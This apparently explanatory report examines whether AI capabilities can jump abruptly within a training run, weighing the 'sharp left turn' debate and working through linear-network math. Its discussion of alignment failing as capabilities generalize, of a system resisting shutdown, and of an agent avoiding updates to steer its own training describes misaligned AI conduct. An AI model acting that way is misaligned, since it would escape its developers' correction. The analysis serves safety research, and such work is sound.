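# Can Capabilities Jump Suddenly Within a Training Run If Training Is Only Local Steering?

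## The worry about a sudden jump and the view of training as steering

The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that an advanced AI system will at some point begin to perform well in many fields far outside its training, and that the methods that had kept its behaviour in line with its developers' intentions will fail at about the same time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, described the hypothesis under that name in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*.

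Neural network training is often described as a long series of small nudges to one network, each depending on what the network already is. This seems to rule out a sudden jump in capabilities, because such a process should apparently produce gradual improvement with plenty of warning. Whether it must do so depends partly on what the hypothesis claims, since it combines several claims that can be true or false separately.

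### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random and the guesses are worthless. Developers adjust the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next.

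Gradient descent is the standard method for lowering the loss. For each parameter, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone moved by a tiny amount. The list of these slopes is the gradient. It points in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, so the method moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step.

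For example, suppose a network has a single parameter θ and its loss is (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope at 0 is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step moves it to 1.08. θ keeps moving toward 3 in ever smaller steps. Each step starts where the last one ended and uses only the slope at that point. The method never tries a hundred values of θ and keeps the best one.

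In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. In reinforcement learning, a reward for what the system does replaces the known right answers, and the updates make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In both cases, a training run is the whole continuous process of adjusting one network's parameters, from the start to the finished model. Developers usually save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, which they can test as they would a finished model. A series of checkpoints therefore records how an ability developed, with gaps between the saved copies.

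The hypothesis depends on the difference between capability and alignment. A system's capabilities are what it can do, such as write software or design an experiment. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers intended. A system that writes excellent software but resists shutdown is capable and misaligned. Either property generalizes if it holds in situations that training did not cover.

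### Selection and control

The idea that training "steers" a network is part of an older discussion of what optimization is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, had proposed measuring the power of an optimization process by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that this conflates two very different types of things.

His model of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that constructs a candidate, such as one combination of weights for a neural network, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. After many rounds, it outputs a single candidate. It could in principle construct any candidate in the space, the quality of a candidate does not depend on which others came before, and only the final output matters. The simplest case of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects the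 rest. Natural selection is far more powerful because it filters repeatedly.

Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which must use its sensor readings to set its actuators. It flies only one path, and each correction affects both the result and which corrections remain possible later. The target is small only relative to all the other places the missile could have gone, so any measure of the missile's optimizing power depends on counterfactuals, which are much harder to specify than a list of candidates. *Control vs Selection* (2024) contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back, which would find the same target by selection.

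Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller, since it plays one game and every move counts, but it uses selection to pick each move, examining many possible moves and scoring them. A good search algorithm does selection, but it also has to decide which candidate to evaluate next. Each evaluation takes computing time, so that decision is a small control problem.

Demski puts gradient descent in this last group. He grants that SGD has imperfect feedback, which is more typical of controllers, but still places it "solidly" on the selection side. He doesn't think the boundary between selection and control is blurred by local search, which looks only at small modifications of its current candidate. He sees local search as a controller used within a search for efficiency, with all the other options still available in principle.

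Demski's checklist gives a more mixed result when applied to gradient descent item by item. A given setting of the parameters has the same loss however the run reached it, which fits selection. (This holds less well in reinforcement learning, where the network's own behaviour produces the experience it learns from.) Only the finished model matters, which also fits. But the settings a run can reach on its next step depend entirely on where it is now, and it follows one path, like the missile. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* raised the same difficulty about natural selection, which can only modify organisms that already exist and in which each organism's success depends on the others around it. If these features disqualify a process from being selection, they also count against natural selection, Demski's own main example.

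Other readers drew the line between selection and control elsewhere, or doubted that there was one. A co-author of the essay on learned optimizers to which Demski was responding welcomed the idea that selection and control are two kinds of analysis that can apply to the same object. Another commenter observed that a gradient method can be described as comparing nearby possibilities and moving to the best one, and a missile as selecting from a space of trajectories. A third thought Demski had the relation backwards, because people search when they do not know which way to go, and go directly once they do. In this commenter's example, the owner of a cold hot tub turns on the heater without first testing heating schedules. In training, the gradient supplies this kind of knowledge, but only about the immediate neighbourhood.

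Later writers have not settled the matter. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) treats selection as a matter of degree: a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning one. It lists gradient descent as a central example and a thermostat as the central counter-example. Sceptics reply that gradient descent has no pool of candidates to accept or reject. Both sides describe the same algorithm, but they disagree about whether the network's successive states, or the directions it could move in at each step, count as candidates.

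This report uses "local steering" for the sceptics' view that training moves one existing model by small updates, each of which depends on what the model already is. The definition borrows Demski's picture of the controller, but he does not hold the view himself. Local steering alone does not imply that performance improves smoothly. Demski mentions in passing that gradient descent can run for millions of iterations before it does anything interesting, and that SGD can sharply worsen performance for a while before improving it again. He presents these as facts familiar to practitioners. They show that someone can describe training as a sequence of local moves and still expect uneven progress, but he gives no measurements, so they do not show how large or sudden the changes can be.

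### The sharp left turn

Soares begins by guessing that a team will at some point build a system that generalizes so well, and so far beyond its training, that it can master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology and more or less single-handedly threaten the world. The system probably won't need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares also guesses that, "in the same stroke" as the capabilities leap, the system's alignment will turn out to be shallow and fail to generalize with them.

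He relies on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection optimized the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of their genes in the next generation, through their own offspring or relatives. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and in their surroundings those drives served fitness well enough. Humans later became able to reason about fitness directly, but they kept the old drives rather than adopting fitness as their goal, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Quintin Pope disputes the analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

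To show how the failure might look from inside a company, Soares describes a fictional team, OpenMind, that trains its systems in many games and simulated environments. The systems follow goals stated in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid stripping the landscape of resources, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system's capabilities jump suddenly. What it learned about avoiding reasoning errors carries over to the new situations, but its willingness to be shut down does not.

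Soares expects capabilities to leap because he sees good reasoning as an "attractor well". A system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different training tasks, so once it starts to absorb them, it improves at all kinds of tasks. He sees no comparable pull toward the goals its developers have in mind. He says recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, could lead to a sharp left turn but isn't required for one, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

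*A central AI alignment problem* offers thin evidence for suddenness. Soares points out that natural selection worked continuously, yet animal capabilities rose sharply when humans appeared. With machines, humans far exceed every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. This is one case, and the machines came from culture accumulated over many generations. Soares knows the objection that culture explains the change but chooses not to argue the point there. He says himself that the essay states his position more than it defends it. He also admits that, inconveniently, his view implies most of the early warning he expects has already arrived, so present sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without the sharp turn he expects could perhaps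 do so too, though he cannot specify the thresholds in advance.

As the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) notes, the essay elaborates a claim Yudkowsky made in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal. His "central result" is that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far. He attributes this to a relatively simple core that explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and he thinks alignment has no equally simple core. Elsewhere in the list, he says that fast capability gains seem likely and may simultaneously break many of the conditions on which alignment depends.

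Yudkowsky's account of the human case is more precise about speed than Soares's. He supposes that the human takeover of the planet took about 50,000 years, and observes that people had not yet departed from the "goal" of reproductive fitness when they took up farming, some 40,000 years in. They departed from it later, when technology, including contraception, arrived in one burst that was very fast relative to natural selection. He expects readers to object that gradient descent is a different sort of process, for example because it has less of an information bottleneck. He answers that evolution is the only observed case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, and that it deserves more weight than such readers give it.

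In that example, the outer process never took a large step. Human genes changed little during the burst, and the speed came from learning and culture, which change faster than genes. For AI, "sudden" can therefore mean two things. Capability might rise within a few gradient steps because the network's parameters have reached a configuration that works far better than earlier ones. Or it might rise with few or no gradient steps because the system has begun to learn by other means, such as keeping notes. Local steering is a view about gradient steps, so it bears directly only on the first kind of rise. That is also the kind for which "abrupt" has a plain meaning, namely that the change takes up a small share of the training run, measured in steps, computing power or checkpoints.

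### Separating the claims

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) broke the hypothesis into numbered claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, and described the breakdown as work in progress.

| Claim | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities generalize far: the system does well in many domains for which nobody optimized it | Main claim |
| 1a | Capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time | Optional |
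| 1b | Capabilities generalize far in a discrete phase transition, rather than continuously | Optional |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked previously fail during this transition | Main claim |
| 3 | Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it | Main claim |

In physics, a phase transition is a change such as freezing. In a training run, it is a short period in which the network's internal mechanism and its behaviour both change in kind. Under claim 1b, the wide generalization happens this way. Krakovna and colleagues mark claims 1a and 1b as optional because they raise the risk but aren't necessary for the threat. Claims 1, 2 and 3 could all still hold if a system became competent in new fields over many months, with each checkpoint a little better than the last.

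In claim 3, Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways people might fail to intervene. They might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they might notice it but fail to solve the alignment problem in time. A sudden transition makes only the first failure much more likely. One coauthor later compared the sharp left turn with a broader "consensus" threat model and judged that the broader model needs claims 1 and 3 but not 1a or 1b. It probably needs only a weaker form of claim 2, that alignment techniques fail in some way for more powerful systems. Conversely, a network might acquire an ability abruptly in the middle of a training run and remain as obedient as it was before.

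For claim 1b, Krakovna and colleagues propose a mechanism in which most of a system's skills improve continuously, but one missing skill limits their use in many domains. When the system gains that skill, the others become useful in those domains all at once. Their main example is situational awareness, a system's understanding of its place in the world and of how it is trained and deployed. With that understanding, it could plan using knowledge it already had. They compare this to a prompt containing a few worked examples, which can draw out an ability the finished model already had without changing its parameters.

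Their mechanisms for claim 1 are also mixed. Some work through gradient descent. For example, training might find a general method of learning that replaces a patchwork of rules of thumb for separate domains. A reader's review appended to *A central AI alignment problem* starts from the same picture, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning runs for a while on a fuzzy collection of algorithms and heuristics. Other mechanisms bypass gradient descent. A system with a memory might accumulate knowledge until it passes a critical point, write documents to itself, or assign parts of a task to other AI systems. Its capabilities could then grow while its parameters stayed fixed.

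Krakovna and colleagues offer possible mechanisms but no observed case of one producing a sharp left turn, so none of this establishes claim 1b. But it does clarify which claims an objection based on the nature of training has to address. Local steering describes how one network's parameters move during a training run. If that description is right, which of these claims does it refute: that capabilities will generalize far, that they will do so abruptly, that alignment will fail when they do, or that nobody will be able to intervene?

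## What the steering argument says, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from local steering to the absence of a sharp left turn has five claims, each serving as a premise for the next:

1. Each training update is small, and it depends on the network as it stands at that moment.
2. New behaviour therefore grows out of what the network already does.
3. So behaviour changes gradually over a training run.
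4. So developers can see an unwanted change coming and correct it.
5. So there will be no sharp left turn.

This chain of premises is a reconstruction, and the writers who come closest to it each defend only part of it. Alex Turner argues that updates build on what a network already computes, but he does not discuss how fast capabilities rise. Quintin Pope thinks that capabilities grow continuously with scale and that developers have good control over training. He also thinks a "fast takeoff", a rapid rise in AI capabilities, remains possible. His doubts about the sharp left turn are not based on the size of the updates. Critics of both writers mostly accept that updates are small but dispute what follows from that.

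### How training produces new behaviour

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the belief that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to have reward as its goal. Turner describes reward as a signal that changes the network, which need not represent reward or pursue it. In his words, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person gives reward by pressing a button each time an AI system puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the network is computing things about trash, cans and its own movements. The update strengthens those computations, so the system handles trash more readily next time. It does not strengthen a plan to seize the button, because the network was not computing such a plan.

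Updates depend on the network's existing parameters, and Turner thinks training most easily changes a network in ways that build on concepts it already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and then meets a frightening bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. He also quotes an earlier essay on the neural tangent kernel, which relates small changes in the parameters to changes in behaviour. The kernel seems to adapt to the task during training, so that the network learns new behaviour faster when it is similar to behaviour it has already acquired. If so, this dependence could make progress uneven, with a network improving slowly until it has a useful concept and quickly afterwards.

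Turner describes reward as creating entirely new lines of thought as well as rearranging what is already there. In the first version of his essay, he said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as not true in general of policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, and Turner says he has not tried to analyse what difference it makes to start from a pretrained language model.

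Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took him to mean that gradient descent is greedy and local, so a system that never thinks about reward will never learn to do so. Christiano agreed that gradient descent does not find the best possible system. But he said the same reasoning would make it surprising that the language model GPT-3 ever uses the meanings of words, if the network at first works only with statistical associations between them. He also thought that one model having a lower loss than another was in itself a strong reason to expect training to arrive at it.

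Turner replied that SGD produces image classifiers from random parameters, even though its refinements are "local in parameter-space". In his maze example, an update on a batch of attempts favours computations that output "right" when the exit is on the right but not when a wall is there. The network must therefore compute something that distinguishes exits from walls, whether or not it did so before. Turner saw no similar pressure to compute the value of the reward signal. He also thought GPT-3 was a poor parallel for reinforcement learning, because a language model's training text supplies the correct next word and therefore an exact direction of improvement.

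They still disagreed about reward, but both accept that local updates can give a network new kinds of computation. New behaviour grows out of old behaviour only in the weak sense that a path of small changes connects the two. Neither discussed how long the change in GPT-3 took or whether it was abrupt, so the example does not show how fast such changes happen.

The path still limits where a run can go. In a separate discussion of reward and selection, a commenter objected to the idea that reinforcement learning exerts pressure toward any model that would earn a high reward, because whether training reaches such a model depends on which models lie nearby. If the models near a high-reward model all earn little, there is no path to it. The discussion then turned to a tree of possibilities, in which fish could evolve into humans or orcas but orcas could not evolve into humans. Another participant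 doubted this because both evolution and training can move through their spaces in any direction, and evolution often arrives at the same trait twice. In either case, the nearby models determine which models a run can reach but not how quickly behaviour changes along the way.

In reinforcement learning, the current model also influences which experiences it learns from. Turner imagined an agent that has always collected raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understood its own training, it might stay out of the maze to avoid becoming a blueberry-seeker, so no update would push it toward blueberries. Jacob Cannell, commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target*, found this bizarre, because an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the larger reward and would normally go and get it. If Turner is right,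 a large improvement could stay out of reach for most of a run and then change behaviour quickly once the agent stumbled on it.

### From small steps to gradual change

A programmer can turn a useless program into a useful one by fixing its last error, which takes only a tiny change to existing code. Unlike programming, training needs a slope to follow, so something must reward partial progress toward the fix. But the loss averages over many examples, so it can fall slowly while training builds the parts of an ability that does not work yet.

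The case for gradual change therefore needs evidence beyond the size of the steps. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) looks to scale for this evidence. He says that larger size or better algorithms affect an individual brain's capabilities continuously, and that this is what matters for predicting how suddenly AI will improve. He also cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the company says it could predict some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

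Burget makes a similar appeal in *All of Joel Burget's Comments + Replies*, responding to the 2025 review of the sharp left turn debate. The phrase "sharp left turn" makes him picture a system getting out of control overnight, so he thinks it is useful to ask how much computing power a given gain in performance requires. He says this question concerns how fast a left turn would happen, not how likely one is.

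Both arguments compare models of different sizes. Performance can follow a smooth trend across finished models even if each run contains a sudden change, at a point that shifts with model size. Other abilities can also appear unexpectedly even when some aspects of performance were forecast successfully.

Human capabilities rose sharply while natural selection kept taking small steps, which is an obvious problem for anyone who infers gradual change from small steps. Pope answers this objection with a more detailed account of culture's role.

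### Pope's account of the human jump

Pope says that in most species, animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learned is lost when they die. Only a slight change in the balance of genes reaches the next generation. Humans, however, use culture to pass on part of what they learn.

Pope estimates the difference this makes by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second. Over a generation of 20 years, that is about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters lasting culture, that is still the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope considers this conservative, because a brain update probably accumulates more information than an evolutionary one. All of these inputs are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on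 their exact values. If the surviving fraction were a hundred times smaller, culture would still advance about a thousand times faster.

On this account, human capabilities jumped because culture began to preserve what each generation learned, not because individual brains suddenly became much better learners. Each generation had already been learning an enormous amount, but the results had been lost. Preserving them made a large surplus of learning available. To repeat this, an AI developer would have to create an inner learning process whose objective does not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

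Pope sees no such reserve in AI development. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large run instead of dividing it among millions of small ones that they then delete. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final run. Researchers have tried placing one learning process inside another, but in the example he gives, the inner process used only 10 to 40 times more computing power than the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process's computation.

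Developers start each new model from scratch, which resembles the death of a generation. Pope replies that each leading model uses geometrically more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of the earlier training would add comparatively little. This counters the use of the human case as a precedent for a jump of the same size and cause, but it does not show that capabilities must grow smoothly within a run.

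### Replies to Pope

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that humans are not the only animals to pass on what they learn. He argued that ways around the genetic bottleneck, such as teaching by parents, evolved many times, yet no other species gained capabilities as rapidly as humans did. As Pope later reproduced the exchange, Kulveit concluded that there must be some threshold that only humans have crossed, and that Pope had explained neither its cause nor its size. Kulveit also said that even if Pope's argument failed, evolution would not be strong evidence for a sharp left turn, because nobody understands well enough what happened to humans.

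Pope answered that in other species these channels are saturated. Parents pass on roughly the same amount in each generation, which gives their offspring a fixed advantage over what genes alone would provide. Human culture can carry an ever-growing amount, so the advantage increases. This does not explain why humans crossed the threshold, but Pope thinks his argument doesn't need to. It requires only that the surplus of learning was one necessary cause of the human jump, and he allows that others mattered too, such as a tendency to learn from other members of the species or not living entirely in water.

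Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, raised a different objection in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope had named two routes to a fast takeoff, in which AI systems could either contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful capabilities. Mowshowitz thought both closely resembled the ways humans learned to train one another through culture. If those produced the human jump, he saw no reason to discard the comparison with humans. Pope replied that the similarity is low for AI research and moderate for data gathering. He expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than the human one, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

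They also disagreed about when one case can inform another. Pope imagined a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and claimed that other carmakers could learn almost nothing from it. Mowshowitz answered that if a dominant company did this, people should trust companies less to notice obvious dangers.

Pope restated his position in terms of probability. Let E be the human jump, and let H be the hypothesis that general features of optimization processes cause such jumps. How strongly E supports H depends on the ratio

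P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Pope reads Soares as putting the numerator close to 1 and the denominator close to 0, which would make the human jump very strong evidence. Pope thinks the denominator is also close to 1, because the jump would have happened for reasons specific to evolution. The ratio would then be about 1, and the human jump would support neither side.

Pope's concession to Kulveit weakens this calculation. If the surplus of learning was necessary but not sufficient, the denominator is close to 1 only if the other causes were also present and were unrelated to general features of optimization. Pope doesn't know what those causes were, so he cannot be confident that both conditions hold. Kulveit's objection therefore leaves the human case as weak and uncertain evidence, somewhat stronger than Pope allows but not strong enough for Soares's argument.

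Others compare training with selective breeding instead, in which a breeder chooses which dogs reproduce. This has the advantage that a person chooses the traits, as a developer does. But a critic pointed out that gradient descent usually improves a single network, while a breeder works with many dogs. The comparison fits a company that trains several models and keeps the best one better than it fits a single training run. Pope also rejects versions that put programmers in evolution's place, because programmers choose training methods for reasons unlike anything that guided evolution.

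Punctuated equilibrium is a pattern in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly. It can be compared to grokking, in which a network changes late and fast from memorizing its training examples to solving unseen ones. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that the two patterns have different mechanisms, and that what they share, that things sometimes change faster than at other times, is true but predicts little.

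### Jumps from other sources

Steve Byrnes, who studies the human brain as a learning algorithm and later wrote *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, answered Pope's challenge to explain how the conditions for a human-style jump could arise in AI. He moved the comparison up a level, treating the world's developers as the outer process, since they copy whatever does best on benchmarks, and each new training run as an inner process with vastly more optimization power. He thought one group's run might produce important new capabilities that the best previous run lacked, and named grokking, algorithmic improvements and autonomous learning as possible causes.

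Pope answered that he did not expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than every predecessor. Byrnes objected that such an increase was far less plausible than any of the three causes he had named. Pope then agreed that sudden jumps from those causes were "more likely", and said his essay was mainly about whether evolution provides evidence.

This concession limits how well Pope's essay can support the case for gradual change. He did not claim that gradient descent rules such jumps out, although he gave no probability, so "more likely" may still mean unlikely. Byrnes's example of grokking bears directly on the claim that small updates change behaviour gradually, because grokking happens within a run. His example of algorithmic improvements is less direct, because an improvement can make one run much better than the last while progress within each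 run stays smooth.

Another commenter under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* proposed a surplus that Pope's calculation omits. Language models have read much of the internet, but they may not understand it well enough to tell which parts are worth learning from or how to combine them. Once they learn how to learn, that knowledge could become more useful all at once. The commenter suggested that the ability to learn may rise gradually, while the amount gained from a lifetime of self-directed study rises abruptly past some threshold, with humans above it and chimpanzees below. This rests on intuition and comparisons between people, and someone replied that they doubted a better grasp of scientific reasoning would add so much. But it shows why counting computing power alone cannot rule out a reserve of unused capability.

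### Learning that needs no weight update

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which researchers also call weights, and on its context, the text in front of it, which may include instructions, earlier work and its own notes. In symbols, the output is

output = f(θ, c)

where θ again stands for the parameters and c for the context. The small size of gradient steps puts no limit on how far c can change while θ stays fixed. A finished model that keeps notes, as in the mechanisms that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, could therefore improve quickly from one task to the next.

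A defender of local steering can reasonably reply that training still had to produce the ability to learn from context, and that this ability may have grown gradually. But a small difference in how well a system learns can become a large difference in what it knows after many rounds of learning. Developers who test checkpoints on short tasks would measure only the small difference.

Byrnes is himself sceptical about how much a model can learn in context alone. In the comments under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he says learning in the weights can do things that "learning" in a context window cannot. He compares this to his belief that no sequence of sights and sounds could give a person a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch in ten minutes. Another participant replied that developers can usually distil what a model works out at runtime into its weights,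 though perhaps not when the model is learning how to learn.

Byrnes worries more about what he calls autonomous learning, in which a system keeps getting better without new human data. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became superhuman after days of training. Its weights changed by ordinary small updates throughout, so this kind of autonomous learning is still local steering. But it shows that a capability can rise gradually from one update to the next and still rise very fast over a few days.

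*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* divides this kind of learning into three parts: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and continuing to build on them. Byrnes thinks Pope's essay discusses the transmission of ideas at length but neglects the selecting and building. AlphaZero could select good ideas because the rules of chess determine who won, and mathematical software can check a formal proof. Mathematicians made progress long before such software existed because they could judge whether an idea made sense, and their judgement improved with practice.

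In 2025 Byrnes judged that public AI models did not yet have the whole combination to any significant degree, but warned that this could soon change. They could accumulate results within a context window or through further training by their developers, but he saw nothing like a person permanently discarding a belief after finding it wrong. Pope's condition for autonomous learning is less demanding, requiring only that a system be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Such a system can improve by generating many answers, scoring them and training on the best, until it reaches the limit of its judgement.

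This would not necessarily be sudden. One of Byrnes's critics argued that autonomous learning is probably less efficient than training on human text, as long as enough text remains. The critic also argued that a fast takeoff from autonomous learning, as from any other method, would require a large algorithmic leap, and saw no special reason to expect one here.

A second commenter pointed to how long experiments take. Suppose a person needs a week to design an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success, an AI system needs an hour to design one with a 75 percent chance, and either experiment takes three weeks to run. The expected successes per day are about 0.50/28 for the person and 0.75/21 for the system, so the system is only about twice as productive even though it designs experiments much faster. Waiting for results limits progress where each idea needs a slow test, and matters less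 for work that a computer can check immediately.

### Whether developers can see and correct the change

The best support for the claim that developers can correct an unwanted change is the control that gradients provide. Pope distinguishes white-box optimization, which can use the system's internal parameters directly, from black-box optimization, which can only try something and observe the result. Gradient descent is a white-box method because it computes how each parameter affects the loss. Pope argues that white-box methods give better control even when the people using them have no idea how the system works inside.

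Evolution and animal breeders lack this advantage. But gradient descent controls only what the loss or reward measures. If a new capability brings an unwanted behaviour that no training example exposes, the gradient won't correct it. Developers first have to notice the behaviour and find examples of it. Byrnes adds that some developers may not test rigorously until a training run is complete, so they would have no chance to intervene during the run even if the change were gradual.

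Pope expects the routes to fast takeoff that he describes to leave room for experiment, because current systems already offer examples of both AI progress and learning from new data. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, by Byrnes, considers a case in which someone starts a new run from random parameters with a better learning algorithm, and the system's capabilities keep rising. Byrnes bets on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run", perhaps lasting a couple of years, but he is less hopeful than Pope about how people will use the time and expects developers to squander it.

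The last step, from correction to the absence of a sharp left turn, also requires the corrections to keep working as the system improves. Pope thinks they mostly will, for reasons that concern how alignment techniques interact with advances in capability and don't depend on gradual improvement. He considers a sharp left turn "more than just a fast takeoff", since existing alignment must also break down, so he can reject it while accepting that capabilities may rise fast. The five-claim argument doesn't support that position, because it gives no reason to rule out a sharp left turn once behaviour changes abruptly.

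## How much behaviour can change over many small steps

Small updates put a mathematical limit on how far behaviour can change, but the limit is tight only for a single step, so small updates don't guarantee gradual change. Even a very simple network's performance can stay flat for thousands of steps before the network learns almost everything in a short stretch.

### What small steps limit

Suppose that moving a network's parameters by one unit of distance never changes some measured behaviour by more than G. The behaviour might be the probability that the network answers a question correctly. If each training step moves the parameters by at most d, then after k steps

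change in behaviour ≤ G · k · d

because each step contributes at most G · d. With G = 2 and d = 0.001, one step can change the probability by at most 0.002. A thousand steps could change it by 2, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 1, so over a thousand steps the bound excludes nothing.

The bound rules out a jump within one step. In this example, going from never right to always right takes at least 500 steps. But those steps could be consecutive in a million-step run where the behaviour otherwise stays the same. The change would then take up only 0.05 percent of the run, which is abrupt. The bound also applies only to behaviour that varies continuously with the parameters. This excludes pass-or-fail scores, because a tiny change can turn a fail into a pass.

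For large networks, G is unknown, and depth is one reason it is hard to estimate. Each layer of a network transforms the output of the layer before, so changes to the layers multiply. If every layer amplifies its input by 10 percent more than before, the output of a 2-layer network grows by 21 percent and that of a 50-layer network by a factor of about 117. For this reason, *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) measures the distance between networks by a product of the relative changes in their layers. It found that in deep networks the loss and the gradient changed almost exponentially as the change in the parameters grew. A value of G that is right near one setting of the parameters can therefore be far too small near another.

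Researchers can also try to enforce a provable ceiling on a network's sensitivity during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) did this for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60 percent accuracy with a ceiling below 2. Matching the 39.4 percent accuracy of NanoGPT, a small general language model, required a ceiling of 10²⁶⁴. Such ceilings usually concern changes to a network's input, so this figure is not a value of G. The network's real sensitivity may be far lower, but a proven limit that large is useless for predicting how a language model will behave.

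The steps are also larger than they sound. If each of a billion parameters moves by 0.0001, the Euclidean distance moved is √10⁹ × 0.0001, or about 3.2.

### A two-layer network that learns late

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations of training for linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. The smallest interesting case has two weights, a and b. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so for an input of 1 the output is u = ab. Training should bring u to a target s. With the loss ½(s − ab)², each step of gradient descent changes the weights like this:

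a → a + η · b · (s − ab)

b → b + η · a · (s − ab)

The change in a is proportional to b. If b is tiny, a has almost no effect on the output, so changing a barely affects the loss. The same is true with a and b swapped.

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal. Saxe and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for small random starting weights. Then u = a². The weight a grows at the rate a(s − u), and u grows at 2a times that rate, which gives

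du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For an output that starts at u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) · e^(−2st))

The same equation describes the spread of a favoured type through a population.

With s = 1, a learning rate of 0.001, and both weights starting at 0.001, the output starts at 10⁻⁶. After 4,000 steps it is still only 0.003, and after 5,000 it is about 0.02. It reaches 10 percent of the target near step 5,800 and 90 percent near step 8,000. No single step moves it by more than about 0.0005. Starting the output at 10⁻¹² instead lengthens the plateau to about step 12,700, but the rise from 10 to 90 percent still takes about 2,200 steps.

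Smaller steps do not make the change more gradual relative to the length of the run. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step moves the output a tenth as far, but the wait before the rise and the rise itself both take ten times as many steps.

This network is simple enough to compare with the bound. While a and b lie between 0 and 1, G is √2, and no step moves the weights by more than about 0.00054. One step can therefore change the output by at most 0.00077, so a rise from 10 to 90 percent needs at least 1,040 steps. The actual rise takes about twice as many. The bound therefore gives a fair idea of the shortest possible rise, but it doesn't predict when the rise will begin.

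A rise that takes 2,200 of the first 8,000 steps is only mildly abrupt. Deeper networks behave far more abruptly. For N layers with equal weights, Saxe and colleagues derive

du/dt = N · u^(2−2/N) · (s − u)

With the same target and learning rate, this gives the following figures for two and three layers:

| Layers | Starting output | Reaches 10% near step | Reaches 90% near step | Rise as a share of all steps up to 90% |
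|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5,800 | 8,000 | 27% |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 12,700 | 14,900 | 15% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 98,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 9,998,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.02% |

The rise takes roughly 2,000 steps in every row. In the three-layer network, no step moves the output by more than about 0.0006.

### Why the wait is long and the rise is short

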